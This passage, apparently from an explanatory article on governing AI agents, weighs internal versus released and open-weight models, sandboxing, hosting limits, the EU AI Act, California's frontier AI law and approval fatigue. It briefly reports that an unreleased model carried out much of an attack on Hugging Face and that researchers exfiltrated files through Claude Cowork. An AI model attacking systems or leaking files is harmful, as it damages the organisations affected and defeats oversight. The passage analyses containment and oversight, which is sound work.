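Keeping a model internal would prevent outsiders from misusing it, and fewer people would be giving it instructions. But an unreleased model carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face, and models that help staff can reach the company's own code and messages. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

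That answer seems right, though it doesn't settle whether to release the model. Release adds misuse by customers to the dangers that already exist inside the company. It also lets outsiders find faults that staff have missed and lets defenders use the model. The sources suggested a compromise in which the companies keep the model and offer outsiders products built on it, for example in science or mathematics. That would restrict what customers can ask for, but the company would still have to contain the model on its own machines.

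A company that has paid to train a model it can't sell is also under commercial pressure to get some return on it, and the obvious way is to give the model more of the company's own work.

### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives up nearly all of these controls. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to run it in a sandbox, what access it gets and whether anyone approves its actions.

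An open model can make containment easier for a careful company. An agent that uses a closed model normally has to contact the developer's servers, and researchers used that connection to get files out of Claude Cowork. The payment company could run an open model on its own machines with no outside connection. It would also decide when the model changed, so it could keep one version long enough to collect a useful record of its work.

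But the same freedom lets a careless company skip the sandbox, and no method of confinement helps if the person running the agent wants to cause damage. Protection then has to come from the defences of the systems under attack and from whatever the developer left out of the weights. Moonshot left out only a small part of its model's hacking skill.

Hosting companies could also apply limits. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent access from a company that runs the model for them and could monitor use or suspend accounts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI competes with open models, but its proposal covers people whom a rule for developers alone would miss. The requirement would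 be hardest to enforce against people who run models privately.

### What the rules require

The main binding rules written for AI cover particular uses or the developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess loan applicants. The supplier must design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A business that uses the system must assign supervisors with the training and authority to do the job. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like these.

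A coding agent that repairs a payment service probably isn't high-risk in this sense. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by, for example, following the Commission's voluntary safety code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is also binding. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both laws, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around oversight. So the law already reaches some internal-only use. But neither law contains a general list of the files, tools or credentials a business may give its agent.

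More specific advice is voluntary, though a customer could make following it a condition of a contract. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agents, which recommends limiting their access to tools and data and choosing points at which a person must approve an action. Anthropic also refers companies to guidance on adopting agents from six national cybersecurity agencies, led by Australia's. It lists a project on agents' identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

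Older laws still apply when an agent does the work. European data protection law, for example, requires a company to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose, whether a clerk or an agent opens the file. For the payment company, this probably limits its agent's access more strictly than any rule written specifically for AI.

Approval fatigue is a problem for any rule that requires human oversight. A company could meet the requirement on paper by appointing a trained clerk to review 400 refund requests a week, even if the clerk approved them all without reading them. An inspector could check for this by adding requests known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejected.
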